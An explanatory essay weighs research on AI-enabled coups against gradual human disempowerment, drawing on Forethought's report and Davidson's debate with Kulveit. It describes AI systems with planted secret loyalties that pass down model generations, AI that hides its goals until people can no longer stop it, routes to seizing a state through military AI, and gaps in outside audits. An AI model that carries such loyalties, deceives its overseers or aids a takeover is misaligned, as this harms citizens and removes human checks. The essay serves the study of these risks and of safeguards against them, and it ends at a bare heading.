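# How researchers on AI and power concentration weigh coups against gradual disempowerment

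## What are the two dangers, and where do they overlap?

Researchers on AI and power concentration study whether advanced artificial intelligence could leave most people with no real say over their own societies, and who would hold power instead. They worry most about two dangers. An *AI-enabled coup* is an illegitimate seizure of a state by one person or a small group, who use advanced AI to do what once took thousands of human supporters. *Gradual disempowerment* is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people, without any coordinated bid for power. In its full form, all humans lose influence, including those who owned the AI.

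### The people involved

Much of the thinking about coups comes from Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford that studies the transition to a world with AI systems far more capable than humans. Private donors fund it, according to its *About us* page. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow there, wrote the main report on AI-enabled coups with Lukas Finnveden, a research affiliate, and Rose Hadshar, a research fellow. Davidson previously worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the UK's AI Security Institute.

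80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers and publishes profiles of the problems it considers most pressing, including *Extreme power concentration* and *Gradual disempowerment*. Hadshar wrote the first, in which she counted only a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration. In such a small field, 80,000 Hours and the nonprofit Forethought are not independent judges. On its fundraising page, *Donate*, Forethought lists its influence on 80,000 Hours' ranking of top problems among its achievements. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organisations would be.

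In January 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, set out the argument for the slow danger. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group led the work. One co-author, David Duvenaud, is a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto and used to lead a safety evaluation team at the AI company Anthropic. Another, Nora Ammann, has discussed coups and checks and balances with Hadshar on Forethought's podcast, so the two groups talk to each other.

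### What each danger looks like

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar gave a simple example of a coup. A head of state brings AI systems into the government and the military, and pushes for developers to train them to obey the head of state personally, ahead of the constitution or the law. Meanwhile, AI replaces many of the officials and court staff who might have objected. When the leader later decides to cancel an election, enough of the state goes along with it because AI systems trained to obey the leader now do enough of the state's work.

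Coup plotters have always needed other people, who can refuse, leak or change sides. AI could remove that check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about *singular loyalty*, where AI systems openly obey one leader; *secret loyalty*, where an AI system serves one person or group while appearing to serve everyone; and *exclusive access*, where only a few people can use the most capable systems. An *intelligence explosion*, meaning very fast progress once AI systems do the work of improving AI, could make exclusive access much more likely by putting one developer far ahead of the rest.

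A coup is the main case of a *power grab*, a deliberate seizure of control over an institution. This differs from *extreme power concentration*, in which a small group of humans makes all the important decisions, however that came about. No government today has that much power, as Hadshar points out, so whoever captured one would still be far from extreme power concentration. A coup could be an early step towards it, or the final step if power were already concentrated in a few places.

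80,000 Hours gives a matching example of gradual disempowerment, in which nobody plots anything. A company's board relies on AI systems for its strategy. When the directors come to dislike the company's direction and try to change it against the AI's advice, the share price plummets because the AI's strategy was far better. The directors keep their seats and votes, but they can't use them to overrule the AI without hurting the company. Similarly, government officials might have the authority to change the AI systems that run public services but not understand those systems well enough to do so successfully.

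### How influence could drain away

It helps to take the argument of Kulveit and colleagues slowly, because most of the later disagreements concern one particular link in it.

They start from the claim that large institutions, such as economies and governments, roughly serve human interests. There are glaring exceptions, and 80,000 Hours names wars and pollution. Still, under these institutions the human population has grown, and people have become richer and lived longer.

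Institutions serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy. But institutions also depend on human labour and thought, which gives people leverage even where nobody designed it as a safeguard. A state needs workers to tax and soldiers to fight. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview. He argued that liberal democracy spread because states that schooled ordinary people and let them vote became richer and stronger in war than rivals that did neither. Historians could dispute that, since the fact that democracy and industry developed together does not show which caused which. The argument can still rest on the weaker claim that being needed gives people some protection.

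AI that does the same work for less would remove this protection. A government that draws its revenue from AI companies has less self-interest in keeping its citizens healthy, educated or content. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this weakening of incentives the *intelligence curse*. Elections could continue, but votes alone would have to keep the government serving its citizens, without the economic dependence that used to help.

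Competition pushes organisations to hand work to AI. The first to do so do not feel that they are losing anything. When a financial firm's AI trading systems beat its human traders, or AI advisers help a politician win an election, rivals copy them. Anyone who holds back on principle risks losing to someone who does not. The AI systems need not deceive anybody. They pursue measures of success, such as profit or approval, that only partly match what is good for people, and this mismatch matters more as the systems get better at pursuing them.

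*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state feed one another, which makes it difficult to use one of the three to rescue the others. The state may struggle to repair damage to the economy, for example, because companies that gain by replacing people also gain by persuading governments and the public to allow it, and each success gives them more money for further persuasion. Media companies could use AI to make increasingly addictive content, which changes what people want and, in time, how they vote. States would also gain new means of influencing behaviour, and citizens would find it harder to organise.

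Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the feedback in such scenarios only ever makes matters worse, whereas past technologies have met organised opposition that slowed or redirected them. The criticism is only partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and Duvenaud expects plenty of protest from citizens who have lost their jobs and have free time. But he also expects governments to respond by restricting civil liberties, since a state could tolerate people blocking roads when most of them had to be at work the next day, but not when a third of the population could do it full time. Resistance in these accounts mostly fails or backfires, and how strong it would have to be to succeed remains an important open question.

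The last step is that the loss of power becomes permanent, since people whose work has no value gain little by going on strike. Duvenaud told Wiblin that a long, comfortable period might come first, in which goods and services become very cheap, people live in something like luxury apartments, and the machine economy keeps doubling in the background. The danger comes when land or energy runs short again. An acre that supports one family could by then support computers that simulate millions of other minds, and keeping it for the family might start to look selfish. The most extreme outcome of this process is human extinction.

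The claim that the owners of the AI systems would lose too seems the weakest part of the argument. Duvenaud compares them to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison is suggestive, but the aristocrats lost ground to other humans, and they did not starve. Duvenaud concedes that he has no conclusive account of why humans could not go on collecting some small rent forever.

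### Three outcomes

This discussion mixes two questions: how people lose power, and who holds it afterwards. Separating them gives three outcomes to compare.

| How most people lose power | Who holds it afterwards | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | A few humans | AI-enabled coup (extreme power concentration, if it goes far enough) |
| Slow drift | A few humans | Gradual power concentration |
| Slow drift | No humans | Gradual disempowerment in its full form |

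*Gradual power concentration*, in which most people lose influence but a few humans keep it, belongs to both literatures. Davidson uses the phrase in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He observes that the outcome resembles that of a coup but the mechanism is very different: elites let markets, competition and cultural change run their course, and everyone else loses influence.

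Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours how this might look in the United States. Elections continue, but parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so the candidates tend to approve of what those companies do. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who promises the most generous handouts wins. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. Voters, who are getting richer, see little to object to, partly because of *epistemic interference*, which is the erosion, deliberate or not, of people's ability to see what is happening and act together on it.

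In the notes to her profile for 80,000 Hours, she writes that the same processes that could disempower all humans could also disempower most of them and leave the rest with extremely concentrated power. She calls the two ideas "highly overlapping" but not identical. Gradual disempowerment includes cases where AI systems end up holding power, while in power concentration, as she defines it, some humans always hold power. Power concentration also includes sudden, deliberate seizures. Her reading list includes the paper by Kulveit and colleagues under the routes to economic dominance, so she evidently regards it as part of the literature on power concentration.

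"Coups against gradual disempowerment" therefore covers more than one comparison. Gradual power concentration, like a coup, leaves a few people in charge, so comparing those two means asking which is more likely, which goes further, and which the public would have a better chance of stopping partway. The full form of gradual disempowerment leaves no human in control, so comparing it with a coup also means deciding whether that is better or worse than rule by a few humans. That decision depends on values as well as forecasts, and Hadshar says in another of her notes that it is not immediately obvious that either outcome is much worse.

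Davidson thinks the drift would probably stop once it reached the elite, unless the AI systems were misaligned. Someone who comes to agree with him should move probability from the bottom row of the table to the middle one. They would then say that gradual disempowerment is unlikely, but they might be just as worried as before that most people will slowly lose their influence.

The bottom row covers several different outcomes. In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, Hadshar distinguishes a world where one or a few AI systems hold most power from a "power shift", in which power stays spread among many actors but none of them is human. She has no firm view on which is more likely. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some such worlds could be pleasant, with benevolent AI systems managing a flourishing human society, or that humanity might one day choose to hand over power to successors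 it considers worthy. The fear is of an accidental handover that few people would have endorsed.

### Misalignment and AI takeover

The table does not include *AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize power for goals of their own and leave no humans in control. Explanations of how this could happen usually begin with *misalignment*, in which an AI system fails to pursue what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system might hide its aims while people gave it more responsibility, then act on them once people could no longer stop it.

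A plotter who wants to use AI for a coup needs a system that does what the plotter intends, at least until the seizure is over. Hadshar notes in her profile for 80,000 Hours that fear of misalignment might deter such people, because the AI could turn on them. Those who went ahead anyway would be giving AI systems control of armed force with few other humans in a position to intervene. These conditions are close to ideal for a misaligned system to seize power, so an attempted coup could end as an AI takeover.

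Gradual disempowerment is supposed to be possible even if every AI system does what its operator tells it to. But Duvenaud told Wiblin he thinks humanity will most likely get some way along the gradual path and then either fail at alignment or suffer a much faster takeover.

The word "misaligned" is also used in different ways. Kulveit and colleagues apply it to institutions as well as to AI systems, and one can be aligned when the other is not. For example, a tax authority's AI might do exactly what the authority wants while the authority no longer serves the public. The participants also disagree about how well an AI system must behave to count as aligned. In a reply to Davidson's notes, Kulveit proposes a fairly ordinary standard, under which the AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He believes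 that all humans could still gradually lose power if AI met that standard. A far more demanding standard would have AI do what humanity as a whole would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Kulveit accepts that the convincing versions of his argument do depend on misalignment if "aligned" means meeting this second standard.

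## How could a small group use AI to seize a state?

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to help. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of all these people.

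"AI-Enabled Coups" considers AI far more capable than any that existed when it was written. Such AI would outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion, cyber offence and public administration, and could control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. The paper's main concern is the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and senior military officers. Its argument does not require developers to solve alignment, and solving it would not remove the danger, because developers who can make AI pursue any goal they choose can also make it pursue one person's goals.

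### Singular loyalty

The authors don't expect AI systems to obey a single leader by default, because systems in government and the military will attract a lot of scrutiny and many people will insist that they follow the law. But leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient AI, even if they aren't planning a coup. In one of the report's invented examples, an army hurries to buy robot soldiers during a standoff with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots would carry out an illegal order.

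It is hard to keep military AI from being used in a coup. Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. To guard against a coup, an autonomous weapon would sometimes have to refuse an order that a general insisted was legal, and many people would hesitate to give a machine that much discretion. A leader could also use AI to write legal justifications that the weapons would accept.

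Once loyal AI does most of the work, strikes and civil disobedience lose much of their force. The new ruler could even use AI to replace the allies who helped with the coup, whereas ordinary dictators have to keep their generals content. Some researchers fear that a ruler with an AI workforce could commit atrocities that no human staff would go along with.

### Secret loyalty

"AI-Enabled Coups" compares an AI system with a secret loyalty to a human spy, except that a few compromised systems could produce a whole workforce with the same loyalty. Officials or foreign governments might plant such a loyalty, but the paper considers leaders of AI projects the greatest danger, especially if they have already replaced their staff with AI that obeys them. As AI systems take over the work of building new ones, each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next. An army might test an AI system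 carefully and still miss tampering from several generations earlier.

### Exclusive access

Only a few organisations develop the most capable AI, and that number could fall because costs are rising and a government might merge the leading projects on national security grounds. An intelligence explosion could also widen the leading project's advantage.

Access could narrow inside a project as well. Many researchers need the best models to do their jobs, so many people know what those models can do. If AI replaces the researchers, perhaps only a few executives will still have access. They might be able to keep the models' abilities secret, since companies had no duty, when the report came out in April 2025, to publish what their internal models could do.

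### How the three reinforce one another

Each of these conditions makes the others easier to bring about. An executive whose AI researchers openly obey him can order them to build secret loyalties into the next generation of AI. A head of state with exclusive access to the best AI adviser can ask it how to get obedient systems into the army, and whether those already there would support a coup. An AI secretly loyal to one person can do its best work only for that person and give opponents bad advice, which creates exclusive access even when everyone seems to have the same product.

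The Forethought report combines all this in a story set in 2030. The US government merges advanced AI development into one project and appoints a Dr Nathan Reeves to run it. Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear what the Pentagon will do with the technology, and his AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation is advanced enough to notice. The military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks with this hidden loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

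Reeves does not seem to start out wanting to rule the country, which is one of the story's more plausible details. But the story depends mostly on his exclusive access to AI this capable. If rival developers or auditors had AI about as good as his, they would have a decent chance of finding the loyalties, and the army could buy from someone else. The paper acknowledges that one dominant project would make the danger much greater, but still describes it as serious with several similarly capable companies.

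### Routes to a seizure

Reeves uses secret loyalties in military AI. A head of state might not need secrecy, because the military's weapons could be designed from the start to put the leader's orders above the law. Someone with much better cyber capabilities than everyone else could instead hack the military's systems, disabling some and taking control of others. Hacking enough systems at once could be feasible if one developer's AI had designed most of them in a hurry, because they might share the same weaknesses.

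Unlike these routes, a secret military build-up doesn't depend on an army having already deployed autonomous weapons widely. Today, anyone raising a private army needs many people and a lot of time, so the authorities notice. A company with automated research and factories could move faster and involve hardly any humans. In the paper's example, an AI company fills its factories with general-purpose robots, and when the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to build an army of small drones. This seems the most demanding route, since the company has to invent years' worth of technology in months and build a huge industrial base before anyone stops it.

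AI could also help with traditional coups. Plotters often succeed by making their victory look inevitable, so that nobody resists. Researchers imagine a group of officers who hack an AI adviser that most of the military relies on and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support.

Democratic backsliding is a slower route, in which an elected leader works within the political system to remove checks on executive power and, in extreme cases, eventually dissolves the legislature. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce laws selectively against opponents or watch far more people. Replacing civil servants with AI removes employees who might stall or leak. That matters most in bodies such as electoral commissions, which exist partly to restrain the executive. AI could also help the leader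 win large majorities through better strategy and more persuasive messages.

Backsliding of this kind could take years, and some of the conditions that make it possible can arise without anyone plotting. According to the main report on coups, job losses and bitter new political disputes will probably raise the risk of a coup, and something like the intelligence curse will probably make governments less accountable. In a coup, unlike in gradual disempowerment, someone eventually exploits this slow institutional decay to take control on purpose.

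### The evidence

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call the risk "alarmingly high" but give no probability, and it is hard to see how they could estimate one from their evidence.

The historical evidence is the strongest part of the argument. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and some plotters won with only a few battalions because they kept other forces from intervening. "AI-Enabled Coups" infers that controlling part of an automated military might be enough. It also notes that coups tend to happen in countries that mix democracy and autocracy, so the history is a poor guide to how often AI would bring down an established democracy. The inference from battalions to robots is weaker. Human soldiers may stay out of a coup because they think it will succeed and don't want to die on the losing side. Robots trained to defend the constitution might fight on regardless,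 and the plotters would then need a much larger share of the force.

The estimates of AI labour rest on very uncertain inputs. They are based on how many AI workers a company could run by 2030 if AI used computation as efficiently as the human brain, which comes to millions or billions of copies. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800, so together they would equal 5 million to 50 billion people. The top of that range is ten thousand times the bottom, and the estimates of the brain's computation used to calculate it differ by the same factor.

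For comparison, about 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. A single company would have far more workers than that at the top of the range, and a quarter as many at the bottom. Even the low end is a lot of labour to direct at weapons or strategy, and the authors think greater skill could multiply its value by ten or more, but it is less obviously enough to overpower a large state.

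In early demonstrations, researchers have also trained AI systems to conceal a goal until they could act on it, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that such deception can survive later safety training. These results make secret loyalties more than speculation, but they don't show that a loyalty to one person could survive several generations of AI and get past auditors who are looking for it.

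The rest of the case consists of invented scenarios like the one about Reeves. They help readers check whether the steps fit together and see where a safeguard might interrupt them, but a coherent scenario can still be very unlikely.

### Safeguards, and who could remove them

The authors believe that countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early enough. Their most general rule is that AI should follow the law, and they add narrower rules for particular routes to seizing power.

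| Route | What makes it possible | Main rules the authors propose |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed military command | Autonomous weapons that obey one leader | No individual controls enough weapons to stage a coup |
| Secret loyalties | Military AI from a compromised developer | Several independent suppliers; AI refuses to help plant loyalties |
| Hacking | A large lead in cyber capabilities | Developers and governments use the best capabilities to secure critical systems first |
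| Secret build-up | Exclusive access to AI that can design and make weapons | Close government oversight of weapons research |
| Ordinary coups and backsliding | Better AI strategy than opponents have, or AI in place of officials | Wide access to strategic AI; no partisan use of government AI |

Developers could write such rules into model specs, the documents that describe how their AI should behave, and into contracts with governments. But somebody has to interpret the rules when they are unclear. If AI tries to infer what the writers of a rule meant, the writers gain a great deal of hidden power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. Courts already interpret the law, but people would ignore a court that suddenly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, whereas an AI trained to defer completely to a committee would obey it even then. If AI relies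 on the wording alone, someone may find a loophole. The paper doesn't claim to solve this problem, but it recommends testing the rules against an enormous number of strange cases.

To enforce the rules, they want independent auditors to have access to a model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the code behind it, to search for secret loyalties. They also want security that even a company's chief executive can't bypass. For example, several people could review all the code used in development, and different human teams could run different stages. Developers should also log how people use their AI, because some misuse looks innocent in a single conversation.

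Sharing access is risky because some capabilities would also help terrorists or hostile states. The authors would therefore share strategic AI widely but keep military capabilities within government, overseen by more than one body. A single national AI project involves a similar trade-off. It might reduce reckless competition and protect the technology from theft, but would also leave the government and the military dependent on one supplier.

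The paper acknowledges that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup could first remove many of the safeguards against one, but argues that removing them is often difficult. A government can't rewrite a company's terms of service by itself, and an executive who cut off information or access would antagonise other powerful people. It is also harder to find an excuse to drop a safeguard that barely slows down research. Many potential plotters may be opportunists who would take an easy chance at power but wouldn't work for years to create one. Nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have a reason to support protections now.

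The point about opportunists seems the strongest. Reeves, for example, would have found it much harder to start if several colleagues had been checking his systems. The reply is less convincing against a determined head of state. A government that dislikes one company's terms can buy from another with looser ones, and the authors' advice to use several suppliers makes switching easier. As some companies and politicians pull ahead, it also becomes clearer who will end up with the most power, and the leaders then have less reason to accept limits on themselves.

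### Capabilities and outside scrutiny in late 2026

The report cited researchers and industry leaders who thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. Progress has been fast since it came out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long human testers take. In METR's original results, this length doubled every four months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the work with much longer tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

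Training has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Models do less well on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Political strategy probably has more in common with these tasks than with coding, so routes to power that rely on superhuman strategy may be further off than the gains in coding suggest.

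Exclusive access depends largely on whether AI speeds up AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts that a METR study at Anthropic found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research.

In response, Davidson writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that he now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but has moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion. For progress to keep accelerating, better AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to speed up research as a whole, and the research has to produce still better AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he used to. The second is less certain, because researchers also need computing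 power for experiments. The doubling in speed rules out the most pessimistic views about this bottleneck, but it could still appear later. Even without runaway acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

Faster AI progress does not necessarily help a small group seize a state. If several companies speed up together, none gains exclusive access to advanced AI. Most of the routes also require armies and governments to hand their work to AI, and tests on software and research tasks do not measure how soon that will happen.

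Outside scrutiny has improved since April 2025, but it falls well short of what Forethought asked for. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its work from the inside. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

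These projects are mainly about AI that misbehaves, whereas anyone searching for secret loyalties has to consider that the AI may be doing exactly what an executive wants. The two overlap somewhat, since an AI that tampered with its successors on someone's orders might look much like one that did so for its own reasons, and Apollo Research could perhaps catch either.

The assessors' limited access is a more serious problem if the suspect is a company's leader. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before it has any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied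 that such assessments have no established standards, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

Anthropic gave METR a close look at its research. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that the company had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative from public view, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Forethought's researchers accept that companies will sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. In those cases, they want the information to go to several independent bodies, including legislators from every major party, so that a company's leaders never answer to just one group of outsiders.

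## Why does Tom Davidson rank coups above gradual disempowerment?

Davidson posted *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* after spending a couple of days on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* dates the post to 2025. He calls his thoughts "very rough" and says he won't spend longer on them. Some of the paper's authors replied underneath, and he changed his wording in response to one of them, so the post is better evidence of how he reasons than of a settled forecast.

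Davidson treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way of thinking about misalignment and power concentration, not as an important danger in its own right. He hasn't heard a version that leaves every human powerless, doesn't depend on misalignment, and is about as plausible as a coup or a takeover by power-seeking AI. He ranks it below coups because he thinks people at the top would probably keep their power, coups concentrate power more, mildly misaligned AI may not stay mildly misaligned, and slow harms leave time to respond.

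### Would the people at the top lose power too?

Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages, but he thinks a small fraction of them would still own capital, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can quickly build more computers to run more of them, and competition would push their pay down towards the cost of that computing power, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people. Humans would therefore still own the wealth, though it would be concentrated among very few of them.

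Kulveit replied that this makes everything depend on the state, which must enforce property rights and collect the taxes. Davidson asked why that would be any more true than it is today. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. That is a good answer for ordinary people but a weaker one for the few Davidson has in mind, many of whom would be running the government or on good terms with it.

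The same person noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. Another commenter replied that rules on who can invest restrict AI systems at least as much as humans. If so, the rules would shift wealth towards the humans who are allowed to invest, which is roughly what Davidson predicts.

Davidson's claim that AI systems couldn't save looks weaker. Even under competition, some companies earn more than they spend and reinvest the difference to grow, and AI systems might do the same. Davidson conceded that AI systems' wages probably wouldn't fall to subsistence, though he expects them to come close. AI systems might also blur the line between their own consumption and business spending, which would make them harder to tax. He called this a distinctive way for the economy to shift towards what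 AI systems prefer.

On culture, Davidson argues that AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money will still choose what to consume. Those who fall for addictive content will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. Kulveit thinks this relies too much on economics, which usually treats consumers' preferences as given. He argues that culture largely sets those preferences, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. He believes, for example, that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money influence American right-wing discussion on Twitter and even what Elon Musk thinks.

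Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems producing the culture. But people already own the businesses that produce clickbait, and they keep producing it because it pays. A commenter made a better argument for Davidson's side, using the example of the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire. The court might have preferred an equally witty writer who flattered aristocrats, but there weren't any. AI could make witty writing cheap to produce. Even if people who favoured human control paid for only 1% of AI content, their content might be as engaging as the rest, and readers could then choose the message they liked.

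### Does holding office mean holding power?

The disagreement is sharpest over the state. Davidson finds it hard to see, concretely, how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were aligned. They could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. They could coordinate fairly easily because there are few of them, and each has reason to keep a bargain because they will keep dealing with one another. At worst, they could sit in a bunker while their AI systems competed on their behalf, then come out and control whatever those systems had won.

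Kulveit rejects the idea that a few dozen people control large states and companies. In his view, the person nominally in charge is often closer to a servant of the institution. English kings once had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the revenue. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects money in the king's name, but the king has very little to do with it. Humans could end up in the same position, nominally owning income that they neither direct nor use.

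Another commenter objected that kings lost their power by force or under the threat of it. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and the American colonies broke away by force. After the French executed Louis XVI, British kings had good reason to agree when Parliament asked for their remaining powers. On this reading, the AI equivalent would be AI systems violently overthrowing some governments and the others surrendering, which is an ordinary AI takeover.

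The history of the British monarchy weakens the claim that power could be lost without a fight. It weakens Kulveit's narrower point less, which is that someone can keep a title while others make the decisions. But in Britain those others were humans with their own interests and the means to rebel, so the monarchy is not a close precedent for a world in which no human decides anything.

Kulveit also asked Davidson to specify whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it serves the US government as an institution, the humans at the top may end up rubber-stamping its decisions. If it serves the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist that. Serving the president personally is the singular loyalty that Davidson and his Forethought colleagues warn about. Their remedy is AI that puts the law above any leader, but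 this could make gradual disempowerment slightly worse, because it would also be harder for a leader to regain control of an institution that is drifting away from human direction.

In reply, Davidson asked why AI that serves the state would go so far as to disempower the state's leaders, and why those leaders wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. He also asked why AI that really served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's comments don't fully answer these questions, although in the last one Davidson assumes that an institution's formal purpose strongly influences what it does.

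### Would good AI advisers be enough?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a related criticism in the discussion of the original paper. As Duvenaud summarises it, AI systems aligned to one person or organisation would at some point start working on the problem for whoever they serve. Another participant added that this wouldn't require much cooperation, because shareholders, board members and officials all want to keep their own power. Each could ask an AI whether a proposed change threatened that power, and vote accordingly.

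Duvenaud called this an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed. He answered that even a perfectly loyal representative may be unable to solve a problem that depends on what everyone else does. He imagines several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or each might try to be the first to commit to a position it can't back down from, while the weaker states refuse any complicated power-sharing deal for fear of eventually losing their independence. He isn't certain which would happen, and says his view depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

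He also compares future humans to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them. These representatives can't always spend their time making money, while other humans care only about their own growth, so the representatives gradually become a small and weak constituency. Developers and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then the rent bankrupts them.

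Another participant reduced the worry to a contest between two teams of humans and AI systems, in which only the team that is more powerful after a week survives. One team tells its AI to maximise power, and the other tells its AI to do so while keeping the humans in charge. The unconstrained team wins, but its humans are no longer in power. The argument's weakness, as a reply pointed out, is that it assumes only one team can survive. If both can, a team that keeps its humans in charge ends up somewhat poorer but isn't destroyed.

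Davidson also thinks the paper too readily treats any handover of decisions to AI as bad. He says humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI that would do better. An owner who lets an AI run a company without supervision gives up decisions but still gets the profits. Davidson therefore counts a handover as disempowerment only if AI stops acting in people's interests, and he doesn't think competition alone would cause that. An owner can compete by telling an AI to make as much money as possible and hand the money over later.

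### What the tenfold estimate compares

Davidson thinks all humans could lose power even if developers solve alignment, but he guesses that such scenarios are "10X less likely than extreme power concentration or misalignment-caused catastrophe." He doesn't say whether he is comparing them with each of those outcomes or with both combined.

Coups and gradual power concentration both belong on the more likely side of Davidson's comparison, since both can lead to extreme power concentration. His estimate leaves out cases where mildly misaligned AI slowly disempowers everyone, some of which might count as catastrophes caused by misalignment. It would therefore be wrong to cite him as saying that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than a coup.

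Kulveit would dispute what counts as solving alignment, since he thinks all humans could lose power to AI that meets an ordinary standard of alignment. Davidson replied that if AI handled conflicts between its developer's wishes about as well as a fairly competent person, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. He was less sure of this if AI handled those conflicts badly and hid it.

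On severity, Davidson says only that coups lead to more extreme concentration of power than the intelligence curse does, and that he finds this more concerning. He doesn't argue for this, but his reason may be that a coup can leave a single leader, whereas the intelligence curse leaves several capital owners, executives and officials who could perhaps restrain one another. This comparison doesn't show that rule by one person is worse than a world in which no human has power. Severity could therefore be a reason to rank gradual disempowerment higher, even though his estimate of likelihood favors coups.

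The following numbers are invented, and show how a tenfold gap in likelihood could disappear once other considerations come in.

| | Extreme power concentration | All humans lose power although alignment is solved |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of it happening | 10% | 1% |
| Harm if it happens | 100 units | 200 units |
| Share of the risk that one more researcher removes | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Expected harm that the researcher prevents | 0.01 units | 0.01 units |

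In this example, the less likely outcome is twice as bad, and an extra researcher removes five times as large a share of the risk, perhaps because so few people have worked on it. Together, these two factors exactly cancel the gap in likelihood. In other cases, they could widen it. Duvenaud himself says that gradual disempowerment is "much less shovel-ready as a discipline" than work on AI systems that turn against people, so an extra researcher might achieve less on gradual disempowerment.

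One of the paper's authors complained that Davidson was holding the paper to too high a standard, since a danger only has to be plausible enough to be worth considering, not as plausible as a coup. The author added that "relying on misalignment" is an extremely weak condition, because current AI systems are not aligned. Davidson agreed that he should have qualified his statement, and he edited it. The complaint seems fair, but it doesn't affect his ranking, since a danger can be well worth studying and still rank below coups.

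### Would mild misalignment last?

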